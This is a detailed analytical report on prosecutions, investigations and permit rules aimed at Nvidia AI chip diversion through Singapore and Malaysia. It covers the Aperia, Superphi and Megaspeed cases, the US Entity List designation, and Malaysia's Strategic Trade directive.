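Gao reports in *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case* that Wei entered his plea on 6 July and that his lawyer called the charges "misconceived". Aperia said that it and Wei were cooperating with the authorities. Wiki.sg reports that a spokesperson for the group also said the transactions crossed several countries with different rules. The defence may use this argument, but complicated rules would not explain a false statement about who would use the servers. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro or Asus of wrongdoing.

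### Superphi and the 917 servers

In November 2026 prosecutors moved on to Aperia's customers, bringing 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, the director of the Singapore company Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). AsiaOne dates the charges to 13 November, but *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Claudia Tan, 2026) dates them to 12 November. AsiaOne lists both companies among the six that prosecutors have taken to court.

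The details of the charges fit money laundering better than consenting to fraud, which is how AsiaOne first describes them. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were benefits of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000, the same as the money-laundering charges in July.

Under this theory, the servers are criminal proceeds. If Aperia obtained a server by lying to Dell, a customer who bought it with good reason to suspect the lie may also have committed an offence, even without dealing with Dell. This lets prosecutors pursue buyers at least one step beyond the original purchaser. But the case against Shi then depends on the case against Aperia, because if a court finds that Aperia did not defraud its suppliers, the servers were not proceeds of that fraud.

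The number of servers indicates the scale better than anything police had released before. AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so 917 of them could contain about 7,300, close to the roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's list of diversion cases implies for Aperia. But police have not specified the chips or where Superphi and NJ Global Financial sent the servers, so nobody can yet tell from the charges how many reached China.

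### The Wall Street Journal's account of Li Ming

Li's fraud charges concern one supplier in a single month, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 21 November 2026 that he took part in major decisions at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company where Alice Huang was managing director, and had a role in other companies trading Nvidia chips. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026).

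Li had allegedly done business with Huang and her husband, Kang Wei, since at least 2021, when the couple founded a cloud company called Century Longteng. A photograph posted on social media in January 2023 identified Li as the company's chief strategy officer. Corporate records showed that until 2024 Century Longteng was a major shareholder in Century Litong, a Shanghai company to which Megaspeed allegedly sent servers in breach of US controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Alice Huang associate linked to Nvidia chip smuggling network*.

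The Journal also looked at a newer company, Novagate Cloud, which people involved in Megaspeed allegedly set up to continue the business. Two Singaporeans listed as its officers reportedly hold the same positions at another company. The owner of that other company is reportedly a director of the Shanghai company's Singapore affiliate. Singapore prosecutors recently charged that director with offences similar to Li's, according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia Chip Smuggling* (2026), which does not name the person.

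The photograph and the records are fair evidence that Li had business ties to the couple. The claim that he helped run Megaspeed is weaker because it relies on unnamed people. None of this shows that he personally sent chips to China. His lawyers declined to comment, and Megaspeed has said that its business is lawful. Megaspeed was not among the companies that prosecutors named in the fraud case against Li and the others.

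The Jerusalem Post reports that Singapore prosecutors allege Li shipped the servers to Malaysia and then to an unnamed third place. In their July statement, police alleged only that he lied about the purchases. Shanmugam had said in 2025 that he did not know whether the servers had left Malaysia.

### Advice to traders and a change in the law

While the first cases were going through court, the Ministry of Trade and Industry and Singapore Customs sent further guidance to traders and the agents who file customs declarations, in a two-page circular dated 4 April 2025. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025) recommends checking customers, screening orders for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes, and getting legal advice when handling controlled technology.

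The circular added no offences. Its strongest warning was for companies that use "fraudulent or dishonest practices" to evade export controls that apply to them. Those can include US controls, so the warning matches the approach in the fraud cases. The circular gives careful companies good reason to ask questions, but it does not penalise companies that choose not to.

The ministry and customs issued another advisory in June. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* (2026), the April and June advisories covered foreign controls on advanced chips and AI, and the importance of accurate export permits. The April circular did not discuss permits, so they were presumably the subject in June. The two agencies have also reminded traders to declare goods' country of origin correctly, which would show where a server was made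 but not its destination.

In October 2025, Singapore Customs' *Advisory* (2025) called for a clear description of the goods, their brand and model, the supplier's name and the end use. These details would be more useful against diversion than a permit that says only "computer equipment", because an officer can compare the model and supplier with the supplier's records. A smuggler can still lie on the form, but specific false details are easier to disprove.

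Parliament also passed the Regulation of Imports and Exports (Amendment) Bill on 6 November 2025, and the act was published on 13 April 2026, according to Global Law Experts. The act creates rules for issuing "trade information certificates", which certify facts about goods, and strengthens customs officers' powers to investigate offences, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Regulation of Imports and Exports (Amendment) Bill Passed in Parliament*. It was not meant to make US chip controls enforceable in Singapore.

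The investigative powers are more relevant to chip diversion than the certificates. In *Wrap Up Speech by MOS Gan Siow Huang* (2025), the minister who presented the bill said it was meant to ensure that certificates are issued properly and that enforcement against offences is effective. Better powers could help customs prove that a company lied on a permit, but would not help much if the permit was accurate and only US law prohibited the shipment.

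Shanmugam told reporters in March 2025 that Singapore's laws were adequate and that the problem was enforcement, though he did not rule out changing the laws later. In November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was still saying that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls.

### What the fraud charges can reach

Customs officers cannot inspect the many chips that are billed to Singapore but never enter the country, a problem of scale that Lawrence Wong acknowledged in November 2026 (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). But if someone in Singapore lied to get the chips, prosecutors may have a fraud case based on the emails and order forms alone.

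Fraud charges are hard to bring over sales in which nobody lies. Suppose a Singapore reseller buys used H100s from a dealer who asks no questions, and exports them to Hong Kong with an accurate customs declaration. The reseller may have broken US law, and BIS could put it on the Entity List. But it has deceived neither the dealer nor customs, so Singapore would have little basis for charging it unless the chips are also on Singapore's control list.

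A change of plan would also be hard to prosecute. If a company buys servers intending to use them, then sells them a year later because its business has failed, it did not lie when it bought them. Prosecutors would need evidence that it already planned to resell them at the time, such as an earlier agreement with the final customer. The 41 sales to Shi's companies might be such evidence against Aperia, if their dates show that it had arranged to resell servers before it ordered them.

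A fraud charge may fail if the seller knew the truth, because the buyer then did not deceive it. Super Micro is an alleged victim in the Singapore case, but US prosecutors allege that its co-founder helped direct the orders in their largest diversion case. As far as anyone has shown, the US case concerns a different buyer, and Gao reports that American officials suspect a company behind Thailand's national AI efforts of helping to smuggle Super Micro servers. Aperia's lawyers could still try to show that someone at a supplier knew or did not care where the servers were going, but there is no public evidence of that in the Singapore case.

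Even a strong case takes time because much of the evidence is abroad. Prosecutors took 13 months to charge a fourth person and 16 months to charge a company, though they had seized dozens of devices at the start. Some of the suppliers' records are in the United States, and Malaysia has the information on where the servers went next. Singapore has had a similar problem in its separate Megaspeed investigation. Lawrence Wong said the United States had not provided all the information Singapore had requested.

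His government is now trying to help the United States enforce its own controls. On 17 November 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access to US technology, Tham reported. A week later the prime minister said the two countries were working on information sharing and a way for "America [to] do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). These measures could help BIS find a company that resells chips without lying and cut off its supply, but prosecutors would still need to prove an offence under Singapore law to convict the company there.

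## The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, rents out computing power on Nvidia chips, many of them in Malaysia. The United States began investigating it in 2024 and Singapore in February 2025. By November 2026 Malaysia was also checking the company's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. None of the three governments has said publicly whether any of Megaspeed's servers reached China.

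### From games to US$3 billion of assets

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It began as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese games business, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Its sole owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, founded in October 2023. Business filings list the same two Singaporeans as the only officers of both companies.

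Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, is not one of them. According to media reports, she stopped being managing director in late 2023, after eight months. But American and Singaporean officials describe her as chief executive in June 2025, so the filings are a poor guide to who ran Megaspeed.

Megaspeed's assets rose from US$33 million to US$3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to US$294 million, AsiaOne reports. But its cash-flow statement shows only US$844,555 spent on investments that year and US$10 million received from financing the year before. Those sums would normally be far larger if Megaspeed had bought most of US$3 billion in equipment with its own or borrowed cash. Suppliers may have delivered on credit, customers may have paid for the equipment, or Megaspeed may have recorded servers as inventory instead of equipment. Its contract records suggest that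 customers paid for a good part of the machines.

### What the US$13.3 billion consists of

In early December 2026 many outlets reported that Megaspeed had made US$13.3 billion in deals. The figure comes from Reuters, which reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries the main Reuters story, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) a companion list of the largest entries.

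The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and transactions between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, some of which overlap, so it is not the amount Megaspeed spent on chips. For example, Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chip for US$547 million, and a separate US$445 million agreement with a customer covers 2,248 "computing modules". The servers and modules are probably the same machines, counted once when Speedmatrix bought them and again when the customer hired them.

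Speedmatrix's equipment orders are a better guide to how much hardware was involved. The largest were with Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker. The chip counts below assume eight chips per server and 72 per GB300 system, which is consistent with the prices.

| Order from Aivres | Units | Value | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 systems | 249 | US$804 million | 17,900 |
| H100 servers | 2,362 | US$578 million | 18,900 |
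| H200 servers | 2,248 | US$547 million | 18,000 |
| H100 servers | 1,088 | US$265 million | 8,700 |
| H200 servers | 818 | US$199 million | 6,500 |

These orders cover about 70,000 chips and total about US$2.4 billion. Another US$136 million went on components for the GB300 systems. Reuters could not establish which orders Aivres fulfilled, and nobody has published a verified count of chips delivered.

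The 70,000 chips equal roughly 120,000 H100s in TPP. Epoch AI's uncertain estimate of 111,000 for Megaspeed's diverted chips is nearly as large as the table's total, and far more than anyone has shown to have left Malaysia.

Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for China's military. Those ties are a reason to look closely at Aivres, but they are weak evidence of where the servers went afterwards. The timing of the GB300 order is more awkward for Nvidia, because Speedmatrix recorded the order in July 2025, a month after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. If Aivres delivered the systems, Megaspeed was still getting Nvidia's newest chips from a server maker after Nvidia had cut it off. Nvidia told Reuters it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell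 to it.

Another, smaller order is also odd, because Megaspeed's Singapore entity agreed to pay US$42 million for 166 units with the H800, Nvidia's slowed-down chip for China, when a Singapore buyer could get the faster H100 without a licence. The H800s may have been cheap stock left over from October 2023, when Washington restricted them too, but at about US$253,000 a unit they cost slightly more than the H100 servers.

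### Alibaba's deposits

Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the customer that appears most often. The Straits Times reports that two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of US$2.12 billion for 615 systems and US$1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. AsiaOne calls the second an order. Both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power until March 2028. A later US$1.1 billion supplement added capacity for delivery by the end of February 2026.

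Each of the two March entries works out at about US$3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix was paying Aivres US$3.2 million for a GB300 system, or US$3.8 million with the extra components. Alibaba's unit was therefore putting up roughly what the machines cost, which would explain how Speedmatrix could order them with so little capital of its own.

It also makes the deals harder to classify. At the time, US rules largely let Chinese companies rent chips abroad, but not buy them without a licence. A customer that deposits the full price of a machine carries much of a buyer's financial risk, even if it gets the deposit back and never takes possession. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions. The records do not identify the end users or show any hardware reaching China.

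### Where Megaspeed planned to put the servers

Most of the sites in the records are in Malaysia. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded a seven-year agreement worth US$897 million for 96 MW at a YTL data centre. A proposed deal in August with Computility Technology would have added 100 MW during 2026. There were smaller leases with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science, and projects in Thailand and Indonesia.

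At the power densities assumed earlier for a Johor campus, the 70,000 chips ordered from Aivres would need about 105 MW. The capacity in the YTL agreement alone would have been enough for most of them. In the Super Micro prosecution, by contrast, the buyer allegedly had nowhere to put its servers. Megaspeed's leases support its claim to be a real cloud company, but it could still have re-exported some servers.

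At least some of the chips seem to have been running in Johor. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre there, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026).

### Singapore's account

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs gave the government's account on 12 November 2026 in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*. In February 2025, police and customs opened an inquiry into Megaspeed, the people who controlled it and other companies. They suspected false declarations in connection with server purchases, the same kind of offence as in the separate fraud prosecutions.

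The ministry said the companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without the goods entering the Singapore market. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared.

On 24 June 2025 BIS carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed, a visit to check that exported goods are where they should be. Huang was present. The check was voluntary, and the ministry says it was how Singapore first learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed. Police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport because she lived outside Singapore and might have left.

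Police then needed evidence from abroad, especially from Supermicro, which they say gave them limited cooperation. On 7 July 2025, police and prosecutors asked US authorities for help, and from September police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. Sixteen months after the first request, the ministry said Singapore had still received little information or help regarding the company.

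Supermicro disputes this account and says Megaspeed was "never" its customer (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer*). The two accounts could both be true, because the inquiry covers several companies and the ministry did not say that Megaspeed itself bought the Supermicro servers. Li Ming, whom the Wall Street Journal linked to Megaspeed's management, faces charges of lying to Supermicro on behalf of a different company. The largest orders in Megaspeed's records went to Aivres, which the ministry did not mention.

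In February 2026 police and prosecutors concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. Police gave her a stern warning, which is an alternative to prosecution, and barred her from coming back. They returned her passport on 26 February and she left that day.

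Police may have had no good grounds for holding Huang's passport once they decided not to charge her. But the US criminal inquiry was still open, and her departure put an important witness out of reach. Bloomberg has reported that she is now in China. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since its inquiry began. The ministry said it had never investigated Huang for espionage.

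### The American inquiry

Four days later, on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their account in a joint statement. They said Commerce had noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June, the same month BIS agents made their visit and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

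The two accounts agree on the June visit and show that the governments had shared little before it. For about four months, both governments were investigating the same company while Singapore, by its own account, did not know about the American inquiry. The joint statement does not mention Singapore's requests for help with Supermicro. Neither government said what the agents found or how many servers they saw. If the agents went only to Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, they could not have counted machines in Johor.

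Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The article reports no known charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November. The joint statement lists 17 defendants in six other semiconductor-smuggling investigations.

US officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026). Beijing denies it, and Reuters could not verify her alleged links to the Chinese government. The allegation has drawn most of the attention, but even if true, it would not show where any server went.

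Singapore and the United States also discussed the case at a senior level when Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, visited Washington on 12 and 13 November. They agreed to keep talking, according to *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026).

### Malaysia and Speedmatrix

Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, first had to explain its earlier visits to data centres that Speedmatrix occupied, which it said were routine verification visits. On 13 November it said that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any of the chips it imported, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

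These statements can be consistent, because an official who sees servers running in a hall learns that those servers are there, but not whether others have left. But in November 2026 customs was trying to answer a question that Singapore's police had been asking since 2025. By then MITI was treating re-export by a particular company as a serious possibility, though in 2025 Malaysian ministers had rejected the broader claim that their country was a transit point for Nvidia chips.

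### Megaspeed's denial

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and its controls are designed to comply with all applicable laws, including American ones. In a statement on 15 November, it said no verifiable evidence supported the allegations against it. Constantin reports that the company also said Huang had officially left on 30 August 2025 and had played no part since.

Her departure does little to help the company. The dated orders in the table came before she left, as did the deposits from Alibaba's unit. By Megaspeed's own timeline, she stayed for two months after the American visit.

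Three days earlier, Megaspeed said it had cooperated with US inspections and had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census is a more useful promise because others can check the company's claim if it lets them see the results.

### The blacklisting

BIS announced on 23 November 2026 (24 November in Asia) that it was adding Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. The six are Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia, Swiftdata and Apex in Singapore, and Megaspeed's Thai and Indonesian subsidiaries. BIS listed the Indonesian subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia, and MITI replied that the company was neither a Malaysian entity nor a data-centre tenant there.

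The listing covers every item subject to US export rules, and BIS will review licence applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cites a "significant risk" that the listed entities are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS does not state in the rule that diversion occurred. BIS can blacklist a company on much less evidence than prosecutors would need to convict it.

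That makes it harder to explain why BIS waited 17 months after its agents' visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying other departments had pushed for a listing. President Trump defended Lutnick as careful not to upset China, ChinaTechNews.com reports. The Justice Department's request for a pause may also have contributed, although neither department has said so.

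Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the listing would work. BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to extend such bans to foreign-made goods, which include most of Nvidia's chips. BIS replied that its existing rules already cover AI chips wherever they are made. The licence rule of 19 November covers AI chips going to Singapore or Malaysia, so the dispute matters less for those countries than it would have a week earlier. But BIS reviews licence applications under that rule case by case, while applications to supply a listed company face a presumption of denial.

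Malaysia responded on 24 November. Tan Ai Leng reports that its investment agency, Mida, would notify every data-centre operator of the listing and advise them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. MITI announced no penalty for ignoring this advice. The advice was broader than the US measure, which restricts the supply of goods and technology but does not in itself stop a data centre from renting space to the companies.

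At least one large operator, DayOne, had already cut ties with Speedmatrix by 3 December, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). This may complicate the search for the servers. If other operators do the same, Speedmatrix will have to move or sell them, and they will be harder to count if officials have not already done so.

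### Why three governments could not trace the servers

Suppose an American maker shipped an H100 server through Singapore to Johor. The maker knows the serial number, the buyer and the buyer's stated use. Singapore Customs has a declaration that the server was going to Malaysia. Malaysian customs should have a record of its arrival, and an inspector in Johor could check the serial number on the machine. If the server went on to China, there may be a false Malaysian export declaration and an accurate Chinese import record, which Beijing has little reason to share.

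Any one of these records is easy to explain away. Singapore could establish what a company had declared, but needed records from where the shipment began and ended to prove the declaration false. The United States could demand records from Nvidia and American server makers, but its agents cannot search a building in Johor on their own authority. Malaysia could send officials into the building, but without the makers' serial numbers and a count of the servers that had arrived, they would not know which machines were missing or how many.

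The governments were also investigating different offences. Singapore had to prove that someone had lied, while the United States had to prove an unlicensed export or re-export. Malaysia was enforcing its own customs and strategic-trade laws. American prosecutors with an open criminal case may have been reluctant to share evidence, even with a government tracing the same goods. Singapore says it also asked the destination countries for information, but its complaint was about the United States, and it did not say what Malaysia had sent.

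A joint count could still answer much of the question. Investigators would collect serial numbers from Aivres, Supermicro and any other supplier, exclude machines that were never delivered, and compare the rest with the machines in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The census Megaspeed has promised could provide a list of the machines in those countries. Officials would have to check that list against the machines themselves and look for swapped serial-number stickers like those alleged in the Supermicro case.

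## Malaysia's permit for exports of US AI chips and its enforcement

Malaysian law had no permit requirement aimed at AI chips until 14 July 2025, when the trade ministry (MITI) introduced one. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of these chips would need a Strategic Trade Permit from that day. The rule itself, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), covers chips from any country but requires advance notice only from people who know or have reason to suspect that the chips will contribute to weapons of mass destruction. An exporter with no such suspicion could conclude from the announcement that it needed a permit and from the directive that it did not.

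### Chips and shipments under the directive

The Strategic Trade Controller, the MITI official who issued the directive, took the directive's technical thresholds from the US rules. A chip is covered if it meets the criteria in any row of this table. Performance density is the same measure of processing power relative to chip area that BIS uses.

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
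| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, even if the chip runs more slowly in practice. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,831, more than three times the main threshold. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, which excludes less powerful gaming cards. A server containing even one qualifying chip falls under the directive.

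The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the range of chips covered mirrors the corresponding entry in US export controls. MITI announced a control on US chips, but the directive does not mention origin, so a Chinese AI chip of equal performance would need the same paperwork to leave Malaysia.

The directive applies to exports, transshipments and goods in transit through Malaysia. It names no destinations, so it covers a server trucked from Johor to Singapore as well as one flown to Shanghai. It also applies in Malaysia's free zones, the fenced areas near ports and airports where traders can store and forward goods largely outside the normal customs system. This matters because smugglers who don't intend to sell goods in Malaysia don't need to take them out of a free zone.

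### From the form to the permit

The directive is addressed to exporters, intermediary companies and freight forwarders. They follow four steps. The first three come from MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, which also contains the form, and the fourth comes from the directive:

1. The exporter compares the product with the thresholds, using the manufacturer's specifications.
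2. If the product meets them, or the exporter cannot tell, it emails an AI Chips Assessment form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment.
3. The secretariat replies by email, telling the exporter whether it needs a permit.
4. If it does, the exporter applies for one and attaches a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export-control classification.

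Exporters must give at least 30 days' notice, and the guideline sets no deadline for the ministry's reply. The notice period is demanding for goods in transit, because a crate may spend only a few hours at Kuala Lumpur's airport, yet someone has to file the form weeks before it leaves the country it is shipped from.

On the form, the exporter gives the chip model and quantity, the end user's name and address, the intended use, the ports of loading and discharge, and the final destination. The exporter also states whether the end user is a military body and whether anyone has sanctioned or flagged it. The exporter may tick "no" on whether it has attached documents verifying the end user, but MITI tells exporters to check their customers before filing. MITI's warning signs fit the diversion cases well and include shell companies, large deals with new or unknown firms, free-zone goods with no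 clear onward destination, and more chips than a data centre has any obvious use for.

The re-export licence matters most in the fourth step. Exporters have to provide it only "if applicable", so those whose shipments need no American licence can presumably leave it out. But a shipment of H100s to China does need one, so a company that cannot get it from BIS cannot complete its Malaysian application. MITI does not have to assess the Chinese buyer itself, because it can rely on the US government's assessment. Singapore advises its traders to take US controls into account but has not made an American licence part of its own permit system for AI chips.

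Failing to give the notice that section 12(1) of the Strategic Trade Act requires is an offence, with these maximum penalties:

| | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional or with knowledge | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | Fine of RM20 million |
| Unintentional or without knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both | Fine of RM10 million |

A company that ships servers worth RM50 million could lose more from having them confiscated than from the largest fine. The prison terms are probably the better deterrent, if prosecutors can identify the people behind the company.

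### A weapons law applied to data-centre chips

Section 12 is a catch-all control. It covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that they will be used in a "restricted activity". The act defines this as any activity that supports the development, production, handling, use or spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activities. The control exists because no list can include every pump, valve or computer that might end up in a weapons programme.

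MITI used this provision for a different purpose. AI chips are ordinary commercial goods that the United States wants to keep from a particular country, and the typical diverted server goes to a Chinese company that wants to train or run AI models. The ministry's documents deal with the mismatch in different ways:

| Text | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Section 12(1) of the act | Anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the goods are for a restricted activity |
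| Directive, paragraph 3 | The same people, for AI chips |
| Directive, paragraph 5 | "Any person" who intends to ship the chips, after the authority has decided whether to allow it |
| MITI's announcement | Everyone shipping high-performance US chips |
| MITI's guideline | Everyone whose product meets the thresholds, or might |

Paragraph 5 is the hardest to interpret. It may apply only to people who have already given notice under paragraph 3, since it refers to a decision the authority makes after receiving a notice. On that reading, it is consistent with the act, but the announcement overstates the law. Paragraph 5 may instead create a separate duty for every exporter. That would match the announcement, but MITI would be using a directive to impose a duty that section 12 does not contain. The controller also cited general powers under section 6, and a court would have to decide whether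 they allow this.

The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim prefers the narrow reading. In *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), it writes that, on a plain reading of the directive and the act, an exporter who neither knows of nor reasonably suspects a weapons link does not have to notify anyone. The firm added that MITI might still demand notice in every case. MITI's guideline does require exporters to file the form whenever the product meets the thresholds, regardless of what they suspect.

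### What an exporter with no suspicion should do

Suppose a dealer in Penang sold ten used H100 servers to an online retailer in Sydney in August 2025. She knew the retailer, which used the servers to recommend products, and had no reason to connect it with weapons. She had no obligations to MITI under the act as worded, but the guideline required her to send the form, wait at least a month and apply for a permit if the ministry asked for one.

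If a dealer shipped ten servers without filing for the permit and customs stopped them, she would have a good defence to a charge under section 12. But her servers would be in a government warehouse, and she would have a lawyer to pay and an angry customer. Filing would delay the shipment by a few weeks, so a sensible dealer files even if her lawyer thinks she doesn't have to. The doubt about the permit's legal basis therefore makes little practical difference to honest traders, who comply out of caution.

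The doubt matters more when the buyer is a Chinese company that wants the chips for ordinary AI work, because these are the exports Washington most wants Malaysia to stop. If the same dealer sells to a games company in Shanghai and describes the servers truthfully on every form, she probably breaks US law unless she has a licence. It is less clear that she breaks Malaysian law, because a games company is not a weapons programme. Soon after the announcement, Baker McKenzie said it remained to be seen how closely MITI would examine exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

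Prosecutors could point to the second half of the definition, which covers transactions with people engaged in weapons activities. A sale to a Chinese conglomerate with a missile business might therefore qualify even if the chips were for another division. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" also appears to be an objective test, so a dealer who ignored obvious signs could be guilty without having suspected anything. But MITI's warning signs mostly point to resale and concealment. For example, a shell company in a free zone is good evidence of an attempt to evade US controls but much weaker evidence that someone is building a nuclear weapon.

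The act's definition also omits conventional military use. MITI says in its guideline that it wants to control chips with potential "military or WMD applications", but the definition includes only the WMD part. The American case for the controls is mainly about China's military modernisation, much of which does not involve weapons of mass destruction.

Malaysia's Strategic Items List, the ordinary control list under the act, covers certain electronics, computers and information-security equipment. Baker McKenzie points out that a server meeting one of the list's entries needs a permit whatever its exporter knows or suspects. Several of the directive's categories refer to these entries, even though the directive is about unlisted goods. Exporters therefore have to check both the list and the directive.

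### The chips remain off the main list

MITI presented the permit as a way to close "regulatory gaps" while it reviewed whether to add US AI chips to the Strategic Items List. Listing them would settle most of the argument about section 12, because the duty to get a permit would depend on what the chip can do, which an inspector can look up, and prosecutors would no longer need to prove what the exporter knew about how the chip would be used.

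A year later Malaysia had not made the change. On 17 July 2026 it notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of "non-automatic licensing" for exports of AI chips, which means the government may refuse an application. The WTO (2026) entry still describes the chips as unlisted strategic goods.

Malaysia notified other WTO members that it was using the exceptions for national security and for protecting human, animal or plant life or health. It also cited Security Council Resolution 1540, a 2004 measure against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The notification supports the broad reading of the permit because it describes the permit as a licence requirement for a class of goods. *Malaysia* (2025), an entry by the independent trade policy monitor Global Trade Alert, also records the directive as an export licensing requirement. However, neither description changes what section 12 requires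 in a Malaysian court.

MITI may have chosen the catch-all control partly because it could cite Resolution 1540. Malaysia has long said that it follows multilateral commitments, and using a weapons provision allowed it to help enforce an American control while pointing to a United Nations obligation. Adding chips to the control list at thresholds that only the United States had written would have made the policy's American origin harder to disguise. This is a guess about motive, and the length of the review may have a more ordinary explanation, such as the time it takes to change a control list.

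MITI had been planning to make such changes easier before the chip dispute began. It consulted companies in January 2025 on 33 amendments to the act and its regulations, along with five new provisions, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia*, and it hoped to bring them into force on 1 January 2026. The Malaysian law firm DNH later placed the chip directive within the same programme of reform. Several of the proposals would affect chip cases:

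- MITI could update the Strategic Items List by a simple notification, without an order in the official gazette.
- Every permit application would need an end-use statement or similar document.
- Officers of the civil aviation, marine and port authorities would gain enforcement powers.
- Inspectors could examine documents and digital data to decide whether goods are strategic or unlisted.
- Courts could accept digital records and the evidence of official technical experts more easily.

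The powers for aviation and port officers look the most useful, since the known smuggling attempts went through an airport. One proposal would weaken enforcement by no longer requiring brokers of civilian goods with military uses to register with MITI, which wanted to concentrate on brokers of military items. Brokers appear in most of the American prosecutions over diverted chips, and registration would at least have given Malaysian police their names.

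### One server's path through Malaysia

An importer who flies a server with eight H100s, built in Taiwan, to Kuala Lumpur for a data centre in Johor makes a customs declaration but does not need a Malaysian licence. In August 2025, the seller did not need a US licence for such a shipment either.

After technicians install the server, Malaysian officials may visit the hall, as they did those occupied by Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, but the importer did not have to register the server's serial number with MITI when it arrived. A year later, the data centre's tenant runs short of money and sells the server to a trading company in Kuala Lumpur. The directive does not apply because the sale does not move the server across a border. US law may treat the sale as an in-country transfer that needs a licence, but Malaysian officials would have no reason to hear of it.

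The permit requirement first applies when the trading company finds a buyer in Hong Kong. To comply, the company would send the form, wait and ask BIS for a re-export licence. It could instead declare the server as "computer parts" and send it by air. Customs can catch this if an officer opens the crate and recognises the server. No import register would show that the server is missing, because none recorded that it was in Malaysia.

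| Event | Does the Malaysian permit apply? | Who could notice a problem |
|---|---|---|
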